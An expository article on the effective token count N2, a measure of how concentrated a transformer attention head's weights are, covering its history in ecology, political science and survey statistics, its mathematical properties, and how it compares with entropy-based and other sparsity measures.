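# Effective token counts: measuring how concentrated an attention distribution is

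## Attention weights and the effective number of tokens

The effective number of tokens measures how concentrated attention is in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains many attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to every token it can read from, and the weights add up to one. The effective number of tokens summarizes these weights in a single number. It is 1 when one token has all the weight, and it equals the number of tokens the head can read from when they all have the same weight.

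People want an effective token count because a head can sometimes attend to tens of thousands of tokens, and nobody can read that many weights for every head, layer and position. A count of 3 may mean that the head is using roughly three tokens, but that does not follow from the arithmetic alone.

### What an attention head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes attention as a function that takes a query and a set of key-value pairs and returns a weighted sum of the values. Queries, keys and values are vectors (lists of numbers). Each token enters a layer with a vector, which an attention head multiplies by three matrices learned in training to get the token's query, key and value.

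Take the query of one token. The head computes its dot product with the key of every visible token (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up) and divides by the square root of the number of entries. The result is a logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, interprets the keys as detectors for certain types of query, which route attention to the relevant value. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_T of the T visible tokens into attention weights:

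s_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_T))

Because of the exponential, the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their weights. A token whose logit is higher by 0.69 gets twice the weight, and one whose logit is higher by 4.6 gets a hundred times the weight. The head then multiplies each value vector by its token's weight and adds up the results to get its output for this query.

Dividing attention scores by the square root of the query and key dimension makes the weights less concentrated. Suppose the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of two vectors with 64 entries then has variance 64 and standard deviation 8, so scores of 8 or −8 are common. When the highest score leads the others by that much, nearly all the weight goes to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax has extremely small gradients when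 scores are this large, which would slow learning. Dividing the scores by 8 returns their variance to 1.

Their model ran eight heads side by side in each attention layer and joined the outputs, so each token has eight separate lists of weights at each attention layer. In the part of the model that generates text, they hid later tokens from earlier ones by setting the hidden tokens' logits to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Hidden tokens do not count towards T. In a language model with this mask, the query at position 500 can attend to 500 tokens. The query at position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1.

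### From a plain count to an effective count

Counting the nonzero weights doesn't show how many tokens a head attends to, because with a softmax the count is always T. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) defines each weight as an exponential, which is greater than zero, divided by a sum of exponentials. A token whose logit is 20 below the highest receives about two billionths of the top token's weight, but both add one to the count. Computers do round very small numbers to zero (in single precision, once a logit falls roughly 104 below the highest), but counting those zeros would mostly measure the number format.

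Counting only the weights above a threshold, such as 0.01, does not help much. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.001, so the count is zero even though the attention is spread as widely as possible. A tiny change in a weight, from 0.0099 to 0.0101, also raises the count by a whole token.

The effective count, N2, avoids both troubles by squaring the weights:

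N2 = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_T²)

N2 can be read as a count because it equals k when k tokens share the weight equally. Each token then has weight 1/k, the squares add up to k × 1/k² = 1/k, and the reciprocal is k. For unequal weights, N2 is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same sum of squares, and it need not be a whole number.

Here is a small case in full, with four visible tokens.

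| Token | Logit | Exponential | Attention weight | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.015625 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.015625 |
| Sum | | 8 | 1 | 0.34375 |

The effective count is 1 / 0.34375, or 2.91, compared with a plain count of 4. It is lower because squaring gives small weights a smaller share of the total. Tokens 3 and 4 together hold a quarter of the attention weight but contribute only an eleventh of the sum of squares, while token 1 contributes almost three quarters of it.

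N2 is 1 when a single token has weight 1 and the rest have 0, since the squares then sum to 1. A softmax over more than one visible token can get arbitrarily close to this limit but never reach it. N2 is T when every token has weight 1/T. All other distributions fall between these two values, and the upper limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A long tail of tiny weights adds little to N2. If one token holds 0.9 and another 999 tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally, the effective count is 1.23, while the plain count is 1,000.

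N2 is often written in terms of norms. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Attention weights are non-negative and sum to one, so their L1 norm is 1, and N2 equals the L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm.

### Where the measure came from

The problem with counting non-zero entries arose before transformers, in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal with p entries from far fewer than p measurements. This works when the signal is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. A signal with k non-zero entries takes about k log(p/k) measurements, so planning the measurements requires knowing k. But the entries of real signals are seldom exactly zero, and when none are, the count is p.

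Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, proposed replacing the number of nonzero entries with the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm. If a vector has k large entries and many small ones, this ratio is close to k, and small changes to the vector change it only slightly. Lopes named it "numerical sparsity" and presented it as a "soft" version of the count. Lopes noted that the ratio had appeared sporadically in other areas, for instance in Hoyer (2004) and Hurley and Rickard (2009), but did not seem well known in compressed sensing. Lopes (2015), in *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, called it "soft" sparsity and placed it in a wider family of measures that ecologists already used to count species.

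In work on compressed sensing, Lopes proved that approximating a signal by its largest entries requires at least about as many entries as the ratio if the error that governs recovery is to be small. For signals with p ≥ 100 entries, keeping 2 log(p) times that many is enough to hold this error to a third. The result holds for any non-zero vector, so it also covers attention weights. However, it only concerns approximating the weights, and a head's output also depends on the value vectors they multiply.

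Theoretical work on training brought the measure to softmax attention. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the soft sparsity of a softmax vector as its L1 norm divided by its squared L2 norm. They used it to check a prediction that attention grows more concentrated during training. Their one-sentence definition cites no earlier use. Their model was a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, so with 256 patches the measure could range from 1 to 256. They applied it to the average of twelve heads' weights rather than to each head separately.

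Their formula lacks the square that Lopes put on the L1 norm. This makes no difference for attention weights, which sum to 1, but it does for other vectors. For (2, 0, 0, 0), Lopes's ratio is 1, as it should be for a single non-zero entry, while the version without the square gives 0.5. The squared form also works on the exponentials before the softmax divides them by their sum. In the example above, (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22 ≈ 2.91, the same as before.

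Several other fields had arrived at the same formula decades earlier. In *Measurement of Diversity*, Simpson (1949) measured the concentration of a population divided into Z groups by summing the squares of the groups' proportions. The sum lies between 1/Z and 1, and Simpson interpreted it as the probability that two individuals, chosen at random and independently, belong to the same group. Ecologists call its reciprocal the inverse Simpson index and read it as an effective number of species. Simpson's interpretation also applies to attention. If two tokens are drawn independently, using the weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) as probabilities, the chance of drawing the same token twice is 0.34375, or about one in 2.91.

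In political science, Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, introduced the measure to describe how fragmented a party system is. Casal Bértoa, in *Effective Number of Parties*, writes it as 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, with separate versions for votes and seats. Survey statisticians know it as Kish's effective sample size. Unequal weights make a survey's estimates less precise, and the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give about the same precision. The blog Healthcare Economist writes the formula as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, in the documentation for the statistical language R, gives Kish's correction as 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean.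 Dividing the sample size by this correction gives the same effective sample size. For the four tokens above, the squared coefficient of variation is 0.375, and 4 / 1.375 is again 2.91.

The sum of squares and its reciprocal go by many names. Cox (2024), in *Stata tip 156*, calls the sum of squares the "repeat rate", a term that seems to go back to Alan Turing, and lists Gini, Yule, Simpson, Herfindahl and Hirschman among the people whose names are attached to it or to related measures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, call the reciprocal the "effective length" of attention and take it from the effective sample size in importance sampling, a statistical method that also uses unequal weights. *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* (2026) uses "participation ratio" for the effective number of keys that a query attends to, and treats attention as nearly all-or-nothing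 when the mean ratio is at most 16. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits "participation ratio" to Bell and Dean (1970) and applies the formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, where it counts effective dimensions instead of tokens. The *inverse* participation ratio, which is easy to confuse with the participation ratio, is the sum of squares itself, so it rises as attention concentrates, while N2 falls.

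### What the number leaves open

Political scientists have long warned about misreading this measure. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* points out that "effective" here means "in effect", and that a value of 3.00 can come from a system with three parties, five, or 23, so the figure should not be used as the actual number of parties. Attention weights have the same ambiguity. Three tokens with a third of the weight each give an effective count of 3. A head that puts 0.577 on one token and scatters the other 0.423 over thousands gives very nearly the same count, but a large part of its output comes from tokens that hardly affect that count. Comparing two heads or two models by N2 therefore requires first establishing exactly what it measures and when other measures of concentration would give a different picture.

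Doubling all four logits in the example lowers the effective count from 2.91 to 1.77, so a model can concentrate its attention by making its queries and keys larger. Adding four more tokens with a logit of 0 raises the count from 2.91 to 5.54, although the original four logits haven't changed. Training can make the logits larger, and longer inputs add tokens. Which effect is stronger in a real model has to be measured, and it may differ between heads.

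A low count does not necessarily mean that the model uses few tokens. A head's output depends on the tokens' value vectors as well as their attention weights, so a token with a large weight and a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that in LLaMA language models, tokens contribute less than their attention weights indicate when their value vectors align poorly with the head's output. Beyond the first layer, the vector at each position also carries information that earlier layers gathered from other positions, so a head that concentrates on three positions may be using information from many more than three tokens. A more direct test is to remove the tokens with the smallest weights and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

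## Mathematical properties of the ratio

The effective count N2 lies between 1 and T, the number of tokens that a query can attend to. The proofs below also show when N2 equals either bound. In them, Q is the sum of the squared attention weights, s₁² + … + s_T², so N2 = 1/Q.

### Bounds

N2 is at least 1. Each attention weight s_i is between 0 and 1, so s_i² ≤ s_i. Summing over the tokens gives Q ≤ s₁ + … + s_T = 1, and therefore N2 = 1/Q ≥ 1. N2 equals 1 only when every weight is 0 or 1, which means that a single token has all the weight.

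The upper bound comes from comparing each weight with 1/T, the value that all of them have when attention is even. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ (s₁ − 1/T)² + … + (s_T − 1/T)² = Q − 2/T + 1/T = Q − 1/T

Let Q be the sum of the squared attention weights w_i over T tokens, and let N2 = 1/Q. The sum of (w_i − 1/T)² expands to Q − 2/T + 1/T, where the middle term is 2/T because the weights sum to 1. A sum of squares can't be negative, so Q is at least 1/T and N2 is at most T, with equality only if every weight is exactly 1/T.

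If only k of the weights are non-zero, applying the same calculation to those k weights gives N2 ≤ k. A plain softmax makes all T weights positive, so the bound is still T, but some methods set small weights to exactly zero. If such a method keeps 64 tokens and rescales their weights to sum to 1, N2 is at most 64.

Lopes proved the bound for any non-zero vector, using the ratio of the squared L1 norm to the squared L2 norm, and explained why a continuous measure can usefully bound the non-zero count only from below. Any vector that contains zeros has vectors arbitrarily close to it that contain none. A continuous function that never falls below the non-zero count must therefore be at least the total number of entries for every vector, so it cannot provide a useful upper bound.

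N2 also rises or stays the same when the weights become more even. Moving an amount δ from a token with weight a to a token with a smaller weight b changes Q by −2δ(a − b − δ), which is zero or negative as long as δ is no larger than a − b, so N2 does not fall. Lopes lists this property for a family of related counts.

### The coefficient of variation

The upper-bound proof contains the variance of the weights. Their mean is 1/T, so dividing the sum of squared differences by T gives a variance of (Q − 1/T)/T. Dividing this by the squared mean, 1/T², gives the squared coefficient of variation:

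CV² = T × Q − 1

Rearranging gives the formula behind Kish's correction for surveys:

N2 = T / (1 + CV²)

When the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean, the effective count N2 is half of T. If a head has 1,000 visible tokens and an effective count of 10, CV² is 99, so the standard deviation is about ten times the mean.

The formula needs the population standard deviation, which divides by T, but many statistics programs divide by T − 1 by default. *Conditional distributions for the nested Dirichlet process via sequential imputation* (2025) derives a separate version of the effective sample size for each choice. The difference is negligible for a thousand tokens, but for four tokens with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, dividing by T − 1 raises CV² from 0.375 to 0.5 and lowers the count from 2.91 to 2.67. When one of four tokens has all the weight, dividing by T − 1 gives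 a count of 0.8, which is below the minimum of 1.

The effective count as a share of the visible tokens, N2/T, equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Tarzanagh and colleagues plotted this share, which ranges from 1/T to 1. A count of 3 is a share of 0.75 when the query can attend to four tokens and 0.003 when it can attend to a thousand. If a head always uses about three tokens, the share falls as the input grows but the count stays about the same, so plots of the two are not interchangeable.

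### Weights that do not sum to one

Three formulas give the same value when the weights sum to 1: the reciprocal of the sum of squares, the L1 norm over the squared L2 norm, and the squared L1 norm over the squared L2 norm. Only the last still gives a count when the weights don't sum to 1.

The last two weights of the four-token example, 0.125 and 0.125, are equal, so any sensible count of them is 2. Left unchanged, they sum to 0.25, and their squares sum to 0.03125.

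| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L1 norm over squared L2 norm | 0.0625 / 0.03125 | 2 |
| L1 norm over squared L2 norm | 0.25 / 0.03125 | 8 |
| Reciprocal of the sum of squares | 1 / 0.03125 | 32 |

Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the L1 norm by c and the squared L2 norm by c², so the ratio stays the same only if its numerator also grows by c². If the weights sum to m, the unsquared ratio is the true count divided by m, and the reciprocal of the sum of squares is the true count divided by m². Here m is a quarter, so the two formulas give 8 and 32. The error grows as m shrinks, so a head that gives nearly all its attention to an excluded token can get a very large count.

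People leave tokens out fairly often, for instance to ignore the first token of a text or to look only at a recent window. Tarzanagh and colleagues measured the attention weights of a classification token, an extra token whose final vector a vision transformer uses to label the image. Their T counts only the image patches, and they state that the weights sum to 1. In a standard vision transformer, the classification token can also attend to itself, so the patch weights sum to 1 only after rescaling. If a tenth of the token's attention went to itself and the patch weights were not rescaled, the unsquared ratio would be about 11 per cent too high.

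The squared form is the usual choice when the entries need not sum to 1. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) applies it to a set of eigenvalues that describe how information passes through an attention step, and notes that rescaling them all leaves the result unchanged. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) points out that one approximation of the effective sample size, a related quantity in statistics, lacks this property. It uses unnormalised weights, so it gives different answers for differently scaled versions of the same problem.

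### The chance of drawing the same token twice

Simpson's interpretation of the sum of squares also applies to attention. If two tokens are drawn independently, with the attention weights as probabilities, both draws land on token i with probability s_i². Summing over all tokens gives the probability that the two draws match, which is Q, or 1/N2.

This interpretation assumes two independent draws from the same weights, with replacement. The arithmetic holds for any attention head, but it doesn't describe what the head does with the tokens. The head adds up all the value vectors in proportion to their weights rather than drawing tokens. The interpretation also counts a match only when both draws land on the same position. If a head splits its attention equally among a hundred occurrences of the same word, the chance of a match is one in a hundred, even though every draw produces that word.

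### The variance of an average

N2 can also be read as the number of tokens over which a head averages. Suppose that one entry of each value vector contains random noise, independent from token to token and with the same variance σ². The head multiplies the noise of token i by s_i, which multiplies its variance by s_i². Variances of independent terms add up, so the noise in the head's output has variance

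σ² × (s₁² + … + s_T²) = σ² / N2

A plain average of k independent values has variance σ²/k, so the weighted average reduces noise as much as a plain average of N2 tokens would. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) states the case of equal weights as a theorem, with variance σ²/T. It cautions that the theorem describes only an averaging effect and doesn't prove that longer inputs lead to sparse attention.

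The calculation assumes that the noise is uncorrelated between tokens, has the same variance for each token, and is independent of the attention weights. *LEDiT* (2025), a paper on image-generating transformers, makes the last assumption explicit in its theorem on the variance of attention outputs, which assumes that the attention scores and the values are mutually independent. In a real transformer, a token's key and value come from the same vector, so a token with an unusual value may well get an unusual weight.

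Even a small correlation makes a large difference. If the noise of every pair of tokens has correlation r, the output variance becomes

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N2)

With an effective count of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 0.109 σ², about the same as for nine independent tokens. At this correlation, it stays above 0.1 σ² however large the effective count is. Neighbouring words in a text are related, so averaging over a hundred of them probably removes much less noise than averaging over a hundred independent words would.

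When the variances are unequal, the output variance can instead be smaller than σ²/N2. If a head gives half its weight to a start-of-text marker whose value vector is the same on every input, and spreads the other half evenly over 100 tokens with independent noise of variance σ², then N2 is 3.96. But the marker contributes no noise, so the output variance is 0.25 × σ²/100, or σ²/400.

Measurements of language models agree with the general direction of the formula. In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) studied the first attention layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and measured how much one entry of its output varied over 100 sequences of each length. When the tokens were chosen at random and positional information was removed, the variance fell roughly as one over the length. It also clearly declined for real sentences,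 whose words are not independent. Li and colleagues prove that the variance vanishes as length grows if the tokens are independent and their values average to zero, but they acknowledge that language models violate these assumptions.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds a similar pattern within a sequence. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, with random inputs, the variance after attention is exceptionally high at the first position and drops sharply at later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its effective count is 1 and no averaging takes place.

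These results support the idea that attention averages noise away, but they are a weak test of σ²/N2. The variance of an average of independent terms usually falls in proportion to one over the length, whether or not the weights are related to the values. A stricter test would compare the variance with N2 at a fixed length, across heads that concentrate their attention to different degrees.

Statisticians have long debated the same step in importance sampling, where a researcher estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. The effective sample size is the number of direct samples that would give the same variance. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the derivation of the usual approximation, 1 over the sum of squared weights, from that definition. They conclude that the derivation requires so many assumptions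 that the result is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states one of these assumptions in its derivation, that the squared deviations of the quantity being averaged are unrelated to the weights.

Several of Elvira and colleagues' objections also apply to attention. The formula does not take into account the function being averaged, although the same weighted samples can work well for one function and very badly for another. For an attention head, each entry of the value vector is a different function of the token, and noise may average out in one entry but not in another. The formula also does not depend on the samples themselves, so a hundred copies of one sample with equal weights get an effective size of 100. Finally, its result can never exceed the number of samples, although the true effective size can.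 This happens in the head with the start-of-text marker, where 101 tokens reduce the variance by a factor of 400.

### How the count responds to the logits

When the logits change slightly, each weight changes by its current value times the difference between its own logit's change and the weighted average change of all the logits. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) derives this rule by differentiating the softmax. If only the logit of token k rises, by a small amount ε, the weighted average change is s_k × ε, so the weight of token k grows by s_k(1 − s_k)ε and every other weight s_i shrinks by s_i × s_k × ε.

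The square of a weight changes by twice the weight times its change. Adding up these changes and dividing by ε gives the derivative of the sum of squares with respect to logit k:

dQ/dz_k = 2 s_k (s_k − Q) = 2 s_k (s_k − 1/N2)

Raising a token's logit therefore lowers the effective count only if the token's weight is already above 1/N2. If the weight is below 1/N2, raising the logit increases the count, because it shifts weight to that token from tokens with larger weights.

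In the four-token example, the threshold is 0.34375, and only the first token, with a weight of 0.5, is above it. The slope of N2 is −1.32 with respect to the first token's logit, 0.40 with respect to the second's, and 0.46 with respect to each of the other two. The slopes add up to zero because adding the same amount to all logits leaves the attention weights unchanged.

As a token's logit keeps rising, the count can first rise and then fall. The exponentials in the example are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Raising the second token's logit from 0.69 to 1.10 changes its exponential from 2 to 3, its weight to 1/3 and the count to exactly 3. At that point its weight equals 1/N2, and any further rise lowers the count. The count is 2.94 when the exponential is 4, 2.39 when it is 8, and 1.12 when it is 100. A head that shifts its attention from one token to another can therefore have a higher count during the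 shift than before or after it. In training, a temporary rise in N2 may simply mean that a head is changing its preferred token.

The threshold 1/N2 equals Q = s₁ × s₁ + … + s_T × s_T, which is the average of the attention weights when each is weighted by its own size. The largest weight can't be below this average, so raising the highest logit never raises the count. The threshold is at least 1/T and can be far higher. If one token holds 0.9 of the attention and the rest share 0.1, the threshold is at least 0.81, and raising any other token's logit initially spreads the attention out.

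Multiplying all the logits by the same factor is simpler, because a larger factor never raises the count. Let λ be the factor and Z(λ) the sum of exp(λz₁), …, exp(λz_T). Wang and colleagues write a family of effective lengths in terms of this sum, and in the case of N2 their expression becomes

N2 = Z(λ)² / Z(2λ)

Taking logarithms gives log N2 = 2 log Z(λ) − log Z(2λ). The derivative of log Z(λ) is M(λ), the average logit weighted by the attention weights that the factor λ produces, so the derivative of log N2 is 2M(λ) − 2M(2λ). The derivative of M is the weighted variance of the logits, which is never negative, so M(2λ) ≥ M(λ) and the derivative of log N2 is zero or negative. It is zero only if all the logits are equal, in which case N2 equals T for every λ.

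For the four tokens, halving the logits raises the count to 3.66, and tripling them lowers it to 1.32. As the factor multiplying the logits grows without limit, the count approaches the number of tokens that share the highest logit, here 1. If two tokens shared the highest logit, the count would never fall below 2.

### Averaging over heads, queries and inputs

A model has many heads and processes many queries, so a published effective token count is nearly always an average. One can average the attention maps and compute a single count, or compute a count for each map and average the counts, and the two results can be very different.

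Averaging the maps before computing the count tends to give a higher count. At each token, the square of the average weight is at most the average of the squared weights. Summing over tokens shows that the averaged map's sum of squares is at most the mean of the separate maps' sums of squares. The averaged map's count is therefore at least the reciprocal of that mean, which is the harmonic mean of the separate counts. It equals the harmonic mean only if all the maps are identical.

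If twelve heads each give all their attention to a different single token, each head has an effective count of 1. Their averaged attention map gives a twelfth of its weight to each of the twelve tokens, so its effective count is 12.

The probability of drawing the same token twice explains this result. For the averaged map, one picks a head at random and draws a token from it, then repeats both steps. The two draws usually come from different heads, so a match depends mostly on whether different heads give weight to the same tokens. The second draw uses the same head one time in twelve, and these repeats limit the count. For H heads, the averaged map's count is at most H times the harmonic mean of the heads' individual counts, and it equals this limit when no two heads give weight to the same token.

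These limits restrict what one can infer from an averaged map, such as the twelve-head average that Tarzanagh and colleagues tracked. If its count were 24, the harmonic mean of the twelve heads' separate counts could be anything from 2 to 24. A fall in the averaged map's count can mean that each head's attention is becoming more concentrated or that the heads are becoming more alike. The count could also stay the same while every head became more concentrated, if the heads also became less alike.

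In at least some models, different heads concentrate on different tokens. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes a classification task in which any single input token is enough to predict the label. A one-head softmax model's predictions were easy to reverse because its attention was concentrated on few tokens. This weakness gradually disappeared with more heads and layers because the heads, though individually sparse, concentrated on different tokens.

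Averaging over queries causes the same inflation. Some heads always attend to the token before the current one. Each of their queries has an effective count of 1, but the average over 100 consecutive queries spreads the weight evenly over 100 tokens and has a count of 100. Averaging over inputs adds another problem because the same position holds a different word in each text. A head that attends only to the one personal name in each text has a count of 1 every time, but its averaged map shows only where names tend to occur.

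Computing the counts before averaging avoids these problems, but leaves a choice between their ordinary mean and their harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the mean sum of squares. The ordinary mean is always at least as large as the harmonic mean, and a few diffuse maps can make it much larger. The table compares both averages with the count of the averaged map for twelve heads.

| Attention of the twelve heads | Mean of the counts | Reciprocal of the mean sum of squares | Count of the averaged map |
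|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each on a different token | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Six on the same token, six spread evenly over 1,000 tokens including it | 500.5 | 2.00 | 3.99 |
| All spread evenly over the same 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the mixed case, neither 500.5 nor 2.00 describes any of the twelve heads. The median or the full distribution of the counts would be more informative than any single average.

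The choice of mean matters when setting a threshold. The limit of 16 in *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* applies to the ordinary mean of the counts for separate queries. Suppose that 63 of 64 queries have a count of 1 and the last has a count of 1,000. The ordinary mean is 16.6, just over the limit, although all queries but one attend to a single token. The harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the mean sum of squares, is 1.02, well under the limit. The ordinary mean is the more cautious choice, since a mean of 16 or less guarantees that at most one query in ten has a count of 160 or more. The harmonic mean gives no comparable guarantee, because it can be below 2 even if almost half the queries spread their attention over the entire input.

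## Other ways to measure concentration, and when they disagree

N2 squares the attention weights, so tokens with small weights have little influence on it. Lower powers give small weights more influence, and higher powers give them even less. If a head has one large weight and a long tail of small ones, counts based on different powers can differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Counts of order q

For any q of 0 or more, except 1, the count of order q is

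Nq = (s₁^q + … + s_T^q)^(1/(1−q))

Setting q to 2 gives N2. Every Nq equals k when k tokens share all the attention equally. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) notes that ecologists call Nq the Hill number of order q and information theorists call its logarithm the Rényi entropy. Lopes used the same family to count the effective entries of a signal.

The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1, Nq approaches the entropy count N1 = exp(H), where H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + … + s_T ln s_T) is the Shannon entropy. At q = 0, every nonzero weight adds 1 to the sum, so N0 is the number of nonzero weights, which is T for a softmax. As q grows without limit, Nq approaches 1 divided by the largest weight.

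Each of these counts is 1 divided by an average attention weight, where every weight enters the average in proportion to its own size. Only the type of average differs. For the four tokens with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the results are:

| Order q | Type of average | Average weight | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 0.297 | 3.36 |
| 2 | Arithmetic mean | 0.344 | 2.91 |
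| Infinity | Largest weight | 0.5 | 2 |

The count never increases with q. Nq equals 1/M, where M is the power mean with exponent q − 1, found by raising each weight s to that exponent, averaging the results, and undoing the power. For two positive exponents a < b, the function x^(b/a) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of s^b is at least the b/a power of the average of s^a. Taking the b-th root of both sides shows that the mean with exponent b is at least the mean with exponent a. A similar argument covers zero and negative exponents. The mean therefore never falls as q rises, and its reciprocal never rises. All orders agree only if the nonzero weights are equal.

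Lopes points out that an arbitrarily small entry counts in full at order 0. At order infinity, an entry hardly counts unless it is close to the largest. Lopes favoured order 2 partly for its guarantees about recovering signals, which do not matter for an attention head. The best mathematical reason to use order 2 for attention is its link to the variance of an average, when the assumptions behind that link hold.

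Different orders can also move in opposite directions. If the four-token head drops its last token and splits its attention equally among the other three, N0 falls from 4 to 3 and N1 from 3.36 to 3, but N2 rises from 2.91 to 3. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) found opposite changes like these in word frequencies when repeatedly fine-tuning GPT-2 on its own output. After nine rounds, a sample of 13,000 words contained 24 per cent fewer distinct words, but its order-2 entropy was 0.91 bits higher, which makes N2 almost 1.9 times as large. The model had lost rare words but used the common ones more evenly. Srivastava recommends reporting several orders instead of one.

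### What N2 implies about the largest weight

Let m be the largest attention weight. No weight exceeds m, so s_i² ≤ m × s_i for every token, and summing over the tokens gives Q ≤ m. The sum Q also includes m² itself, so Q ≥ m². Taking reciprocals,

1/m ≤ N2 ≤ 1/m²

N2 equals the lower bound when all the nonzero weights are the same size. It approaches the upper bound when the head spreads the rest of its attention over very many tokens.

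For a given N2, the largest weight lies between 1/N2 and 1/√N2. If N2 is below 2, a single token must have more than half of the attention. If N2 is 100, the largest weight could be anything from 0.01 to 0.1, so we can infer much less about the top token from a large N2.

### One large weight and a long tail

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 999 tokens. The sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.3²/999 = 0.49009, so N2 is 2.04, just below its upper bound of 1/0.7². The entropy is 2.68, so N1 is about 14.6.

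The top-mass count is the smallest number of tokens whose weights add up to a chosen share of the attention. Here, reaching 90 per cent takes the top token, with its weight of 0.7, and another 0.2 from the tail, where each token has a weight of about 0.0003. That requires 666 tail tokens, so the count is 667. It would be 1 for a share of 70 per cent and 35 for 71 per cent.

None of these numbers is wrong, but they are useful for different purposes:

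- N2 describes how often independent draws agree. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* interprets the order-2 count as the expected number of pairs one has to draw to get a matching pair. Here that is 2.04 pairs, nearly always because both draws land on the top token.
- N1 describes the uncertainty of a single draw. The drawn token is as hard to guess, in the sense of Shannon entropy, as one picked from 14.6 equally likely tokens, or about 3.9 bits.
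- The top-mass count is what an engineer needs when deciding how many tokens to keep in memory without losing more than a tenth of the attention weight.
- The order-infinity count, 1.43, depends only on the size of the top weight.

A longer tail widens the gap between the measures. With 99,999 tokens in the tail instead of 999, N2 is still 2.04, but N1 rises to 58 and the top-mass count for 90 per cent rises to 66,667.

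N2 does, however, set a minimum for the top-mass count. If k tokens hold a share τ of the attention, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives τ² ≤ k × (the sum of their squared weights) ≤ k × Q, so k ≥ τ² × N2. Diao, Wang and colleagues proved a more general form of this bound in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) to estimate how many parameters a neural network must keep when pruning removes the smallest ones. For 90 per cent of the attention, the minimum is 0.81 × N2, so a head with an N2 of 1,000 needs at least 810 tokens. With an N2 of 2.04 the minimum is only 2 tokens, but the head above needs 667, so a low N2 doesn't guarantee that a few tokens are enough.

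### Measures on a fixed scale

Other common measures run from 0 to 1, or nearly so, instead of counting tokens.

Normalised entropy is H divided by ln T. It is 1 for even attention and 0 when one token has all the weight.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income and wealth, starts by sorting the weights from smallest to largest, s₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍T₎. It is then

G = 1 − 2 × Σ s₍k₎ × (T − k + ½)/T

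where the sum runs over k from 1 to T. It is 0 for even attention and 1 − 1/T when one token has everything.

Hoyer's measure is (√T − L1/L2)/(√T − 1), where L1 and L2 are the norms of the weights. The ratio L1/L2 is the square root of N2, so the measure equals (√T − √N2)/(√T − 1). It is 0 for even attention and 1 when one token has all the weight.

| Measure | Weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | Weight 0.7 and 999 equal small weights |
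|---|---|---|
| N0 | 4 | 1,000 |
| N1 | 3.36 | 14.6 |
| N2 | 2.91 | 2.04 |
| Order-infinity count | 2 | 1.43 |
| Top-mass count, 90 per cent | 4 | 667 |
| N2/T | 0.727 | 0.002 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.875 | 0.388 |
| Gini index | 0.313 | 0.699 |
| Hoyer's measure | 0.294 | 0.986 |

The head with the long tail is less concentrated than the other head by N1 and the top-mass count, but more concentrated by N2 and all four measures on a fixed scale. Whether one head is "sparser" than another can therefore depend entirely on the measure.

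At a fixed T, Hoyer's measure is N2 on a different scale, so it ranks heads in the same order. When T changes, the same N2 can give a different Hoyer value. For example, an N2 of 2.04 gives 0.57 with 4 visible tokens and 0.986 with 1,000.

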